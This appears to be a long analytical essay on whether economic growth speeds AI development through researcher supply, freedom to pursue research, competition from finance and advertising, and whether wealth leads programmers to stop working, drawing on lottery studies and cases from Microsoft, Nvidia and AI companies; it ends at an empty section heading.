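In an essay on immigration, the programmer and start-up investor Paul Graham (2014) argued that training can make people competent programmers but not exceptional ones. He thinks the best programmers also have an aptitude for the work and an unusual interest in it, and that they invent things an ordinary programmer would never think of. As evidence that great programmers are scarce, he cited a start-up with about 70 programmers whose chief executive would have hired 30 more the next morning if great ones had been available.

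If Graham is right, building more computer science departments would produce many more ordinary programmers but few great ones. Economic growth could still increase the number of great programmers without making anyone more gifted. Graham assumes that aptitude is spread evenly around the world, so about 95% of potential great programmers are born outside the United States. Someone born with that aptitude still needs schooling, a computer and a reason to take up programming, which growth could provide.

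In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule tested whether talent goes unused. They followed people who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students, between 1981 and 2000. Each extra point out of 42 was associated with about 2.6% more mathematics papers and 4.5% more citations later on. But contestants from low-income countries published 34% fewer papers and received 56% fewer citations than contestants with the same scores from rich countries.

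This is good evidence that ability alone is not enough. If the contestants from low-income countries had published as much as equally able contestants from rich ones, they would have published about 50% more. The true loss is probably greater, because a child has to attend a decent school to be entered for an Olympiad. But a contestant who became an excellent programmer and published no mathematics would count as wasted talent in these figures, even though AI development would have benefited.

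Rich countries waste talent too. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues found that children whose parents were in the top 1% of earners were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-average incomes. Differences in early test scores explained only part of the gap. Children were also more likely to become inventors if they grew up around inventors. Higher average income does not necessarily bring poor children into contact with inventors, so growth in an already rich country may leave much of its talent unused.

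### Where leading AI researchers come from

China shows how quickly a growing country can become a major source of AI talent. The think tank MacroPolo recorded where researchers with papers in the top fifth at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, earned their undergraduate degrees and where they worked.

| | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% |
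| First degree in India | 8% | 5% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |

Conference papers are an imperfect guide to who determines how fast AI develops, since companies keep much of their best work secret. Among researchers who wrote the top 2% of papers in 2022, 28% had first degrees from the United States and 26% from China. The gap between the two countries was much wider in 2019.

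The United States employs far more leading researchers than it educates, so its supply depends on conditions in other countries. Most Chinese researchers who move there seem to stay. Of 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. China is also keeping more of its graduates. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution examined about 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work.

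Growth helped to pay for this expansion, but government policy also mattered. China began rapidly enlarging its universities in 1999, and the number of new students rose from about 1.1 million in 1998 to 6.6 million in 2010. India has a similar population and its economy has also grown quickly, yet its share of leading researchers fell between 2019 and 2022. The number of Indian researchers may not have fallen, since China's rise pushed down everyone else's share. India's income per person is about a fifth of China's, so it may be at an earlier stage.

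If India had supplied as many leading researchers as China in 2022, the world would have had about 42% more of them. With equal weights on researchers and compute and σ at 1, that would have meant 19% more research from the same chips. An ordinary boom in a rich country would produce a much smaller gain, but India would need many years of growth and investment in education to supply that many researchers.

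### How long growth takes to produce a researcher

The delay depends on how old people are when growth improves their prospects. The table assumes that children start school at 6, enter university at 18, and spend four years on a first degree and five or six on a doctorate.

| What growth makes possible | Time until more people do AI research |
|---|---|
| Higher pay attracts trained people from other fields | A few months to two years |
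| More graduates can afford to take a doctorate | 5–6 years |
| More school leavers can attend a good university | 9–10 years |
| More young children can attend a good school | 21–22 years |

Someone can start AI research without a doctorate, which cuts about five years from each of the longer routes. But becoming a leading researcher usually takes further years of practice. China's share of leading researchers rose sharply about two decades after its universities began to expand, which fits the slower end of the table.

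AI companies have grown much faster than education could train people for them, so nearly all their recruits must already have the necessary skills. They come from universities, other technology companies and fields such as physics. Until companies have hired most of the suitable people, the number working on AI can rise quickly even while the world's supply of talented programmers hardly changes.

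Growth in rich countries mainly affects how researchers move between jobs. It lets AI companies offer them more, but it does the same for banks and other software firms, so its effect depends partly on what researchers choose to work on. Growth in poorer countries is more likely to add people who would otherwise never have become researchers. It may also help companies in rich countries, because more families can afford to send a talented child abroad to study.

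The growth of poorer countries could be one of the most important ways the economy speeds up AI if advanced AI is decades away, as many people thought in 2013. If it is only a few years away, today's growth can do little more than move around people who are already trained. A student who began a doctorate in autumn 2026 will finish in about 2031 or 2032, at least three years after March 2028, when OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher.

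## Does a strong economy free top programmers to work on AI?

A strong economy frees some programmers to choose their own work, but not all of them choose AI. The effect on the speed of AI development is probably much smaller now than when jimrandomh described it in 2013. Most AI research then paid less than finance or advertising, so a programmer with savings could afford to switch to it. AI companies now pay more than almost anyone else, and a programmer who no longer needs the money is as likely to leave AI as to join it.

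The argument has four steps. Prosperity gives programmers savings and outside job offers, which let them refuse dull work. Once free, they choose AI, and the AI work they do is productive. The number of people this adds to AI research is

extra AI researchers = F × (q − p)

F is the number of programmers whom prosperity frees, and q is the share of them who then choose AI. p is the share who would have worked on AI if they had not been freed, because it was their best-paid option. The first two steps determine F, and the third determines q. jimrandomh did not mention p, which was small in 2013. If p is larger than q, freeing these programmers reduces the number who work on AI.

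### Can prosperous programmers refuse dull work?

People leave their jobs more often in good times. About 1.3% of American workers quit each month in 2009, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and about 3% did at the end of 2021. But most people who quit take a similar job for more money, so the higher rate doesn't show that workers leave to do something they find more interesting.

Savings matter more for someone who wants to do research that nobody will pay for. A programmer who spends $150,000 a year needs $750,000 to work unpaid for five years, and also gives up five years of salary. Few people have that much. The economists Erik Hurst and Annamaria Lusardi found in 2004 that wealth made almost no difference to whether American households started a business, except among the richest 5%. Starting a business, like doing unpaid research, means giving up a steady wage for an uncertain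 result. If the same is true of research, general prosperity frees few people to do it, while a technology boom that makes programmers rich could free many more.

Booms also make some jobs harder to leave. Technology companies pay partly in shares that employees receive over several years, and those who quit early lose the rest. If an engineer has received $400,000 of shares and is due another $400,000, a doubling of the share price raises the engineer's savings to $800,000, but it also raises the amount lost by quitting to $800,000. Savings also do little for people whose visas tie them to an employer. A foreign programmer on an American H-1B visa who quits generally has 60 days to find another sponsor. This rule affects many of the AI researchers who moved to the United States from abroad.

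The best evidence on how personal wealth affects inventive work comes from the 2008 financial crisis. *Do Household Wealth Shocks Affect Productivity?* (Bernstein, McQuade and Townsend, 2021) compares inventors who worked for the same firm and lived in the same metropolitan area, but whose homes lost different amounts of value. In a recession, employers cut research at the same time as their employees get poorer, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Colleagues at the same firm faced the same cuts, so a difference in their inventive work is more likely to come from their own finances.

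Inventors who lost more housing wealth became less productive, and their work was worth less to their firms. Moves to less innovative employers or positions did not explain the decline. It was larger among people at greater risk of financial distress, and an earlier version of the study found that it affected high-impact, complex and exploratory projects most. People who might lose their homes seem to have avoided projects that could fail. But their employers may have been exploring more, as firms tend to do in recessions.

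This suggests that money affects the work inventors do, but it only partly supports jimrandomh's argument. Most of the inventors Bernstein and colleagues studied kept their jobs, so the results are weak evidence about whether richer people leave to pursue their own ideas. The study also measured the effect of losing wealth, not gaining it. A recovery in house prices may help an engineer who was close to default but do nothing for one who already had $2 million. Top programmers are more often like the second engineer, so an ordinary boom probably helps their work less than a crash hurt the work of people with large mortgages.

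### What do researchers give up for freedom?

Scientists accept lower pay for jobs that let them do science, but this is hard to see by comparing different scientists' salaries. Suppose an outstanding biologist could earn $140,000 at a firm that keeps its research secret or $120,000 at one that lets its staff publish. A less accomplished biologist could earn $95,000 or $80,000 at similar firms. If the outstanding biologist chooses to publish for $120,000 and the other chooses the secretive firm for $95,000, freedom to publish appears to raise pay, even though each would earn less at a firm that allows it.

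Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by comparing multiple job offers made to the same postdoctoral biologist. Firms that let their scientists do more science tended to offer less money. Firms whose scientists publish may also learn more from outside research and pass some of the gain on in wages, but on balance the scientists' preference for doing science outweighed this effect. The lower pay did not appear when Stern compared different people without accounting for their ability.

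Ilya Sutskever left Google to help found OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and paid him $1.9 million in 2016. He told The New York Times that he had turned down offers worth several times as much. But he was already doing AI research at Google, so his willingness to accept less pay only changed where he did it.

A stronger economy helps programmers save, which makes it easier to live on less. But it also brings better offers elsewhere, so they give up more pay by choosing a job with more freedom. If that job pays 15% less, they give up $15,000 a year when salaries are $100,000 and $60,000 when they are $400,000.

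The effect of a strong economy also depends on how much top programmers care about money. One commenter in Yudkowsky's 2013 thread had heard that geniuses typically care about it less than other people. If that is right, many of those who wanted to work on AI were already doing so on a modest salary, so a strong economy would have freed fewer people to join them.

### What do free researchers produce?

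Good evidence supports the fourth step, though it comes from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two ways of funding research in American universities. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large charity, funds people instead of projects, for about five years at a time. It usually renews the funding at least once and lets researchers drop an idea that isn't working. The National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, funds specific projects for three to five years. Its reviewers want a detailed plan and often some early results, which favours safe ideas.

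The comparison was difficult because the institute picks scientists who are already doing very well. Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious prizes for young researchers, most of whom relied on government grants. They removed 49 people who had no close counterpart in the other group. They then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the institute's scientists and measured how each group's output changed over time.

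| Papers published after appointment | Institute's scientists compared with similar prize winners |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Among the most-cited 5% | 55% more |
| Among the most-cited 1% | 97% more |
| Less cited than anything the scientist had published before | 35% more |

The last row makes the result more convincing. If the institute had only picked people who were about to succeed, those people should not also have had more failures. More of both suggests that the scientists took bigger risks. They also changed subject more, and their papers used newer keywords.

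The two groups published at about the same rate for the first three years. The institute's scientists began to publish more only after four or five years, by which time an economic boom may be over.

The institute also gave its scientists more than freedom. They had more money, although they published no more papers per dollar than scientists on government grants. They also got expert criticism from one another and faced a serious review at the end of each term. About 15% lost their support at the first review, and 28% of the rest lost it at the second. A programmer living on savings can fail for as long as the savings last, but has no reviewers and perhaps no colleagues. The results therefore apply better to a well-funded laboratory with patient managers than to someone working alone at home.

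Some researchers also pursue their own ideas against their funders' advice. In 1980 the government's reviewers advised the geneticist Mario Capecchi to drop one of the three projects in his grant application, a method for altering chosen genes in mammals. He put almost all his effort into it anyway. It worked, and he shared a Nobel prize in 2007. People as determined as Capecchi need prosperity less than the argument assumes, although he took a large risk with his career.

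If the same results held in AI, giving one researcher in ten this kind of freedom would raise the field's total output by about 4% and its most-cited work by nearly 10%, after a delay of several years. That would be worthwhile, but an AI company gains about as much from a few weeks of staff growth.

### The pull of finance

Booms also improve programmers' alternatives to working on AI, and for decades the best-paid alternative was finance. In *The Making of an Investment Banker*, Oyer (2008) used the careers of Stanford business graduates to measure how much the stock market affects who works on Wall Street. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Are Wall Street Careers Just the Luck of the Draw?*, 26% of those who graduated two years before the 1987 crash became investment bankers, compared with 17% of those who graduated two years after it.

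This would matter less if the extra recruits soon left. Oyer reasoned that they would leave if bankers are born, because people who joined only because times were good would be unsuited to the work, but that they might stay if bankers are made by the skills and contacts they pick up in their first few years. Students cannot know when they apply what the market will do two years later, so whether they graduate in a good year is partly luck. Oyer found that those who graduated into a rising market and went to Wall Street were no more likely to leave than others, and that starting there made people more likely to work there later. He estimated that someone who graduated in a good year and became a banker earned $1.5 million to $5 million more over a career than the same person would have earned after graduating in a bad year and starting elsewhere.

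A short boom can therefore take people out of other work for decades. But Oyer studied business graduates, few of whom would have become AI researchers. He also counted venture capital as investment banking, so some of the bankers in his study probably spent their careers funding technology companies.

Marin and Vona (2023) cite research showing that the share of graduates from top French engineering schools who worked in finance rose from 2% in 1986 to 8% in 2011. They also cite a study of MIT science and engineering graduates, which found that finance was the most popular industry but did not systematically attract the best prepared. Even at its height, finance employed a minority of these engineers, and it did not especially draw those who would have been most useful for developing AI.

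Growth was probably not the main reason finance appealed to people. Philippon and Reshef (2012), in *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry*, studied pay from 1909 to 2006. Finance paid unusually well before 1940 and again from the late 1980s, and they link both periods to light regulation. In 1990 finance workers earned the same as equally educated people elsewhere, and by 2006 they earned 50% more. The American economy also grew fast in the post-war decades between these two periods, but finance offered no such premium then. A growing economy draws engineers into finance only if something else, such as deregulation, lets finance capture a large part of the gains.

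Some researchers who mattered to AI have left for finance. Peter Brown and Robert Mercer led IBM's work on translating languages with statistics, an ancestor of today's language models, until the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies hired them in 1993. Several colleagues followed. The American economy was growing at the time, but IBM was heading for a record loss, so they may have left as much because of IBM's troubles as for the money.

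Money has also come back from finance to AI. The Chinese investor Liang Wenfeng made a fortune with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by computer, and bought thousands of Nvidia chips for it. In 2023 he used High-Flyer's money and some of its staff to start DeepSeek. A 2020 count of talent lost to Chinese finance would therefore have included people who later built one of the country's best AI laboratories.

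### Advertising took programmers and paid for laboratories

jimrandomh's remark about getting people to click on ads echoed a well-known complaint. Jeff Hammerbacher, who had built Facebook's data team, told Bloomberg Businessweek in 2011 that "the best minds of my generation" were working on exactly that, and that it "sucks". His own career fits the first two steps of the argument closely. He left a bank for Facebook, left Facebook in 2008 after about two years, and helped found a successful software company. He could then do what he liked, and he chose medical research. His data skills would have been useful in AI, but in terms of the formula he counts towards F and not q.

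Advertising profits also paid for AI research. In 2017 advertising brought in about $95 billion for Google, or 86% of the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet. That year eight Google researchers published the Transformer, the neural network design on which nearly all leading language models are based. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, lost about £470 million in 2018, and Alphabet later wrote off £1.1 billion that the laboratory owed it. Few universities or start-ups could have lost so much money for so long. Facebook also used advertising profits to set up its own AI laboratory in 2013.

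A programmer who improved Google's advertising was therefore helping AI indirectly. How much depends on the share of the extra profit that the company spent on AI research. If an engineer adds $1 million a year to profits and the company spends 5% of that on AI research, the engineer's work funds $50,000 of research a year. That is a tenth of the cost of an AI researcher at $500,000 a year. An engineer who could do the researcher's job equally well would therefore contribute ten times as much by switching to AI, which supports Hammerbacher's complaint.

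By 2026 these companies were spending a far larger share of their money on AI. If they spend 80% of the engineer's extra $1 million on AI, that is $800,000 for chips and staff, which is more than a researcher's salary. Leaving advertising therefore no longer clearly speeds up AI, though a programmer who dislikes the work may still be right to leave.

Companies also learned from their work on advertising and recommendations how to train models on enormous amounts of data, predict what people will do and run large data centres. AI laboratories needed all these skills. Programmers who spent their twenties on ads could use those skills later, when better-paid AI jobs appeared.

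### Programmers who paid for their own AI research

Jeff Hawkins fits jimrandomh's account well. In 1986 he began graduate study at Berkeley, hoping to work out a theory of how the brain thinks, but he found nobody there who would supervise it and returned to the computer industry. He then designed the PalmPilot, a handheld computer that became one of the great successes of the 1990s technology boom. His wealth let him return to brain research in 2002, when he set up a neuroscience institute. In 2005 he co-founded Numenta, a company that tried to build intelligent machines on the same principles as the brain.

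It is less clear that Hawkins made AI arrive sooner. Numenta published its ideas for two decades, but today's leading systems came from a different line of research, neural networks trained with large amounts of data and compute. Because he was independent, Hawkins could ignore that research both when most people thought it unpromising and after it began to work.

John Carmack, the programmer behind the games *Doom* and *Quake*, took longer to reach AI. When he first became rich, he spent his spare time and millions of dollars on rockets through Armadillo Aerospace, which he ran from 2000 to 2013. He turned to AI in 2019, after several years in virtual reality, and in 2022 he announced that his AI company, Keen Technologies, had raised $20 million. He said he could have funded it himself, but that having other people's money at stake would make him more disciplined. He chose to give up a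 little of his freedom, much as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute limits its scientists' freedom by reviewing them.

These cases show that some programmers who become rich go on to work on AI, but not how often this happens. Hawkins and Carmack are famous partly because they work on AI. To estimate q, we would need a list of all the programmers who became rich enough to do as they pleased in, say, 2000, and a record of what each of them did next. Many would have started another company, invested in other people's, or taken up a hobby. Even among the few people discussed here, Hammerbacher chose medicine and Carmack worked on rockets before AI.

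Self-financed research has also become harder as leading systems have grown more expensive. Carmack's $20 million is enough to experiment with new ideas but not to compete with the largest companies. Only billionaires can still finance AI research on that scale themselves.

Some people who got rich in technology paid for others to work on AI. OpenAI started with about $135 million in donations, less than $45 million of it from Elon Musk. Its donors had mostly made their money in technology, and their donations let researchers work for several years without having to sell anything. In the 2013 thread, one commenter noted that a weak economy had come with growing inequality, which left a small number of people directing a growing share of the world's resources. For AI, a few very rich donors may have mattered more than thousands of moderately rich programmers. But by 2019 OpenAI needed more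 than donors would give, so it created a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

### From universities to companies

The largest shift in AI talent has been from universities to companies. In 2011, 41% of new AI PhDs from American and Canadian universities took jobs in industry and 42% in academia. By 2022, 71% went to industry and 20% to academia, according to Stanford University's AI Index. The pay offers of 2025 widened the gap further, and the Trump administration's proposed cuts to the National Science Foundation gave academics another reason to leave.

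Whether these people gained or lost freedom depends on what they wanted to do. A professor can in principle study anything, but only with the equipment available. When researchers at Brown University surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in 2024, two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power at three or less out of five. Someone whose idea needs a thousand chips has more freedom at a company that owns them than at a university without them.

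Stern's biologists accepted lower pay for the freedom to publish their research, but companies have meanwhile become stricter about publication. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back strategically important papers for six months. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, some of them in the laboratory that Facebook had set up in 2013 for open-ended research. Yann LeCun, who founded that laboratory, announced the next month that he was leaving to start a company. He thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence and wanted to build systems that learn how the physical world works. In January 2026 Jerry Tworek, who had helped create OpenAI's reasoning models, left OpenAI, saying he wanted to explore research that was hard to do there.

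LeCun and Tworek were free to refuse work they did not want, as jimrandomh expected of people in a strong economy. But their freedom came mostly from the AI boom rather than from growth in the rest of the economy. The boom had made them wealthy and made investors eager to back them. They also moved from one kind of AI research to another, so they did not increase the number of people working on AI.

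The table uses the formula to show how much this matters if there are 1,000 top programmers and a boom frees 50 of them. The shares are invented, but the first row resembles 2013, when few top programmers worked on AI, and the other two resemble 2026.

| Already in AI because of pay (p) | Freed programmers who choose AI (q) | AI researchers before | AI researchers after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
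| 3% | 20% | 30 | 38.5 | +28% |
| 50% | 40% | 500 | 495 | −1% |
| 50% | 100% | 500 | 525 | +5% |

In the first row, the boom increases the number of AI researchers by more than a quarter, even though only a fifth of the freed programmers choose AI. In the last row, all of them choose AI, but the number of researchers rises by only 5%. The field is already large, and half of the freed programmers would have worked in it without the boom, because a programmer doesn't need to be rich to work on AI once it is the best-paid choice.

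Freedom could still affect how fast AI develops by changing which ideas researchers try. Large companies mostly improve methods that already work, and a few independent researchers might find a better one, as happened when neural networks were unfashionable. Such people are hard to replace, so a boom that supports even a dozen of them could matter more than the table suggests. Any benefit would probably take years. If researchers take as long to pull ahead as the biologists in Azoulay and colleagues' study, one who left a large company at the start of 2026 would begin to show the benefit around 2030, although AI agents that run experiments could shorten the wait.

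## Do top programmers stop working when they get rich?

Some top programmers stop working when they get rich, but many carry on, often at their own companies. Studies of lottery winners show that wealth makes people work somewhat less, and some researchers at leading AI companies have now made enough from their shares to retire in their thirties. But the best-known people who have left those companies have mostly started new ones, so AI has lost less of their work than their departures suggest.

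### Higher pay and greater wealth

A rise in share prices produces only the wealth effect, so people who own shares tend to work less. A lasting pay rise also makes people richer, but they then lose more earnings for each hour they take off, which gives them a reason to work more. Economists call this the substitution effect.

For a permanent pay rise of 1%,

percentage change in hours = substitution effect − wealth effect

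*The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) estimated these effects for Sweden by fitting a model to the behaviour of lottery winners. The substitution effect was about 0.1 and the total was close to zero, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. If programmers behave the same way, economic growth that only raises their salaries will hardly change how much they work. Growth that also raises share prices could make them work less.

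### What lottery winners do

Lotteries can show how wealth affects how much people work, because they make people richer at random. Comparing rich programmers with poorer ones would not isolate this effect, because some of the rich ones got rich by working unusually hard. Cesarini and colleagues studied about 200,000 Swedish lottery players and compared winners who had the same chance of winning each prize but won different amounts.

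Lottery winners' yearly earnings before tax fell by about 1.1% of the prize, and the effect lasted more than ten years. A prize of 1 million kronor, about $140,000, reduced yearly earnings by 5.5% of the average. It also cut the working week by 1.3 hours and the share of winners with a job by about two percentage points. Most of the fall in earnings came from people who kept working but for fewer hours.

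Americans responded about twice as strongly. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, used tax records to follow about 90,000 people who won at least $30,000 in a lottery, and compared them with people who won later. Each extra $100 of wealth reduced a household's yearly earnings by $2.30 on average, and by $3.10 among the highest-earning quarter of households.

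Better-paid winners were less likely to quit. An extra $100,000 lowered the chance that a winner had a job by 5.2 percentage points in the lowest-earning quarter and 2.3 points in the highest. High-income winners mostly kept working but earned less.

The table applies these rates to a programmer who earns $500,000 a year.

| Windfall | Yearly fall in earnings at the Swedish rate | Yearly fall at the rate for high-earning Americans |
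|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $11,000 (2% of salary) | $31,000 (6%) |
| $5 million | $55,000 (11%) | $155,000 (31%) |
| $20 million | $220,000 (44%) | More than the whole salary |

The last row is too large an extrapolation from the evidence. The typical American winner in the study received about $44,000 after tax, and those who won more than $1 million cut their earnings by less than $1 for every $100 they won. This is partly because someone who earns $35,000 a year cannot cut their earnings by more than that. A highly paid programmer could cut much more, so these winners are a poor guide to what a programmer would do with $20 million.

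The lottery studies also offer evidence on whether wealth leads people to more interesting work. American winners became more likely to move to employers that paid lower wages, perhaps because they cared more about the job and less about the salary. Winning also led some to start businesses, but almost all of these businesses earned $15,000 a year or less. Swedish winners changed employers and occupations no more often than other players, and their income from self-employment fell. A windfall therefore does not reliably turn employees into entrepreneurs, though few of these winners had the skills or contacts of a top programmer.

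### Share prices, age and retirement

Most of what economists know about wealth and retirement concerns people in their sixties. Among American lottery winners aged 62 to 64, an extra $100,000 raised the chance of leaving work for at least a year by about five percentage points, from a baseline of 43%. In Sweden, where the pension system steers most people to retire at 65, Cesarini and colleagues found that lottery wins had no clear effect on retirement.

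Studies of share prices have given less consistent results. Golosov and colleagues cite three that found almost no effect on retirement and one, by Sevak, that found an effect about as large as that of a lottery prize. The effect is hard to measure because people who expect their shares to rise may change their plans beforehand, and because share prices often rise when jobs are plentiful and well paid, which gives people a reason to keep working. Lotteries isolate the wealth effect better, but a boom brings higher share prices and better jobs together, so it could affect retirement less than the lottery results imply.

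A programmer of 35 also needs much more money to retire than a worker of 62. Golosov and colleagues convert a prize into a yearly income by assuming that winners spread it evenly until age 80 and earn 2.5% a year above inflation on what remains. On those assumptions, $5 million provides about $326,000 a year from age 62 but only about $180,000 from age 35. The younger person gives up three decades of salary, and may find that the field has changed after a few years away.

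Getting rich may also lead younger people to work less. In Sweden, a prize of 1 million kronor cut earnings by 5.9% among winners aged 21 to 34, compared with 8.9% among those aged 55 to 64. But a young programmer who stops working can start again, so a departure at 35 may be temporary.

### Inventors after a stock-market listing

When a company lists its shares on a stock exchange, employees who own some can usually sell them after a waiting period, so many become rich at about the same time. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Bernstein (2015) studied what happens next by comparing American companies that completed a listing with others that applied for one but withdrew.

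The two groups might have differed anyway, because a company with weak prospects is more likely to withdraw. Bernstein therefore used changes in the Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology shares, in the two months after each company applied to list. A company was more likely to withdraw if the index fell. Such a fall is mostly bad luck for the company, so he could use it to compare companies that listed with similar ones that did not. As a check, he found that changes in the Nasdaq at other times had no effect on a company's later inventions.

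Going public made other inventors cite a company's new patents about 40% less often, which suggests that the inventions were less original. The number of patents did not change. According to Andrews (2013), who summarised the research for Stanford, inventors were about 18% more likely to leave a company if it went public. If 100 of every 1,000 inventors would have left anyway, that means 18 more departures.

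The inventors who stayed account for more of the decline. The quality of their patents, measured by citations, fell by 48%. Some may have tried less hard once they were rich. They also owned a smaller share of whatever they invented next, because the company had sold part of itself to outsiders.

However, managers may have changed more than the inventors did. Executives of a listed company have to explain their research to shareholders, and a safe project is easier to explain than a strange one. In a 2011 draft of the study, Bernstein tested this by looking at companies where the chief executive also chaired the board and was therefore harder to dismiss. These companies' patents lost less originality, and fewer of their inventors left. Whether the chief executive chairs the board should not affect how rich the inventors become, so pressure on managers probably explains part of the decline.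 Bernstein could not rule out that wealth explains some of the rest.

Some of the inventors who left kept inventing. Companies that listed produced more spin-offs, new firms founded by former staff. The listed companies also hired new inventors and bought other companies, whose patents made up almost a third of their total over the next five years. A strong stock market makes listings more likely and so leads to more of these departures, but many of the inventors who leave stay in the field, for example by moving to a spin-off.

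### The Microsoft millionaires

Microsoft's early employees are more like today's AI researchers than lottery players are. The company paid them partly in stock options, and its shares rose more than a hundredfold between 1986 and 1996. *The Microsoft Millionaires Come of Age*, a New York Times article, cites an economist's estimate that about 10,000 of them had become millionaires by 2000. Shaw (2012), who worked there, puts the number at 12,000 and recalls that many were in their twenties and thirties. Some called themselves "lottery winners".

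Many of the employees Microsoft made rich did leave. *How Microsoft's Brain Drain is Bleeding the Company* (Webster, 1999) repeats a joke that Microsoft staff "call in rich" instead of sick and never come back. More than half a dozen senior executives had resigned or gone on leave in the first half of that year. But the article also reports that roughly a third of Microsoft's 30,000 employees were already millionaires. That is about 10,000 people, which matches the economist's estimate of how many people Microsoft had made rich in total. Both figures are rough, but together they suggest that most of the millionaires were still working there.

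One million dollars was also not enough to retire on comfortably at 30, since it provides about $34,000 a year under the assumptions that Golosov and colleagues use. Employees with more than a million dollars could afford to refuse higher pay. Ramesh Parameswaran left Microsoft in 1999 to found AskMe.com, and one of his former managers, who was still at Microsoft, invested in it. He told Fortune that once pay was no longer the issue, "there's not much they can say" (CNN Money, 2000).

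Others left technology altogether. The Seattle Times interviewed Betsy Davis, who had joined Microsoft in 1983 as a temporary typist and stayed for 14 years. She later ran a shop, chaired the board of a wooden boat centre and studied marine carpentry. Julie Edsforth returned to her earlier ambition of becoming a social worker. As these cases show, many Microsoft millionaires were not programmers, so counting every departure would exaggerate the loss of technical talent.

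Wealth was only one of the reasons people left Microsoft. In a blog post, the programmer David Bau (2005) writes that the rising share price gave ordinary employees the financial freedom to look for other work without risk, and that he was one of those who left. But people kept leaving after the price had fallen and settled at around $26. Bau passes on a theory from someone he calls Dave that Microsoft had become less fun and that its most interesting people tended to move on.

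Bau himself later worked at Google, earned a doctorate at MIT and became a professor who studies how neural networks work inside. Paul Allen, who founded Microsoft with Bill Gates and left in 1983, funded an AI research institute that opened in Seattle in 2014. Both men contributed to AI many years after leaving Microsoft, so a study that ended in 2005 would have counted them as having left the field for good.

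People who take a retirement offer do not always stop working. In 2026 Microsoft offered long-serving employees its first voluntary retirement programme. GeekWire's *Choosing their own moment* reports that some of those who took it planned to retire, while others had plans that included start-ups, a doctorate, conservation work and a return to a manual trade.

### Semi-retirement at Nvidia

Employees who get rich can also stay and do less. In late 2023 Business Insider reported that some long-serving staff at Nvidia were coasting in "semi-retirement" and that this annoyed their colleagues, who raised it with the chief executive, Jensen Huang, at a company meeting. TechSpot's *Nvidia's success is making some now-wealthy employees complacent* reports that Nvidia's shares had risen around 1,200% over the previous five years.

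By contrast, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reports in *Nvidia employees often work seven days a week and until 2 a.m* that many Nvidia employees had become millionaires but still put up with punishing hours. Employees who left early would lose shares, the "golden handcuffs" in the headline.

Huang's biographer, Stephen Witt, puts more weight on the work itself. He told Fortune (2025) that Nvidia's engineers felt they could not walk away from a "once-in-a-lifetime opportunity", but also said the company was very generous with shares.

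Nvidia reports that the share of its staff who left in a year fell from 5.3% to 2.7% as the company's value passed $1 trillion. This is evidence against mass retirement but not against coasting, because someone who receives valuable shares for little effort has no reason to resign. The complaints at a staff meeting and the stories of work at 2 a.m. don't show how many employees coasted and how many kept working hard.

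### Share sales and departures at AI companies

AI companies have started to make their staff rich before going public. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares to investors at a $500 billion valuation. If 1,000 people took part, they received an average of $6.6 million each. Before tax, that would give a 35-year-old about $237,000 a year until age 80.

These sales can encourage employees either to leave or to stay. Turning shares into cash makes it possible to retire. But it also means employees no longer have to wait for a listing, or join another company, to get their money. Those who keep some shares, or are due to receive more, still gain if the company succeeds.

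Many of the prominent people who left AI companies in this period went on to found others, much as LeCun did when he left Meta:

- Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025.
- Liam Fedus left OpenAI in March 2025 and co-founded Periodic Labs, which uses AI for research in the physical sciences.
- Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Elon Musk's company xAI, left in August 2025 to set up an investment firm that would support AI start-ups and safety research.
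- David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, left in early 2026 to start his own AI laboratory.

This list is biased, because founders need publicity to attract investors and staff, while researchers who retire do not announce it. Company-wide retention figures are more useful. In 2025 the investment firm SignalFire found that about 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. Some of those who left clearly went to rivals, but the figures do not show how many of the others stopped working.

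People can give away their wealth without leaving their jobs. Dario Amodei was still Anthropic's chief executive in January 2026, when he wrote that all the company's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Someone who plans to give away most of a fortune may even work longer to have more to give.

The effect on AI therefore depends on what people do with their wealth.

| What a rich researcher does | What AI development loses | What it may gain |
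|---|---|---|
| Retires | All of the researcher's later work | A vacancy for someone else |
| Coasts | Part of the work, while the job stays filled | Advice from an experienced colleague |
| Founds an AI company | Time spent on raising money and hiring | New ideas and new investors |
| Founds a company in another field | The researcher's work on AI | Little, unless the company uses AI heavily |
| Turns to philanthropy full time | The researcher's own work | Money for other researchers, if the donor favours AI |

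A team leader who loses interest but stays in the job may slow AI more than one who retires, because a retired leader has to be replaced, while one who stays may control people and chips for years. Founding a company can also slow AI for a while if it breaks up a productive team. Thinking Machines Lab lost several of its founders within about a year, including some who returned to OpenAI.

### Sergey Brin's return

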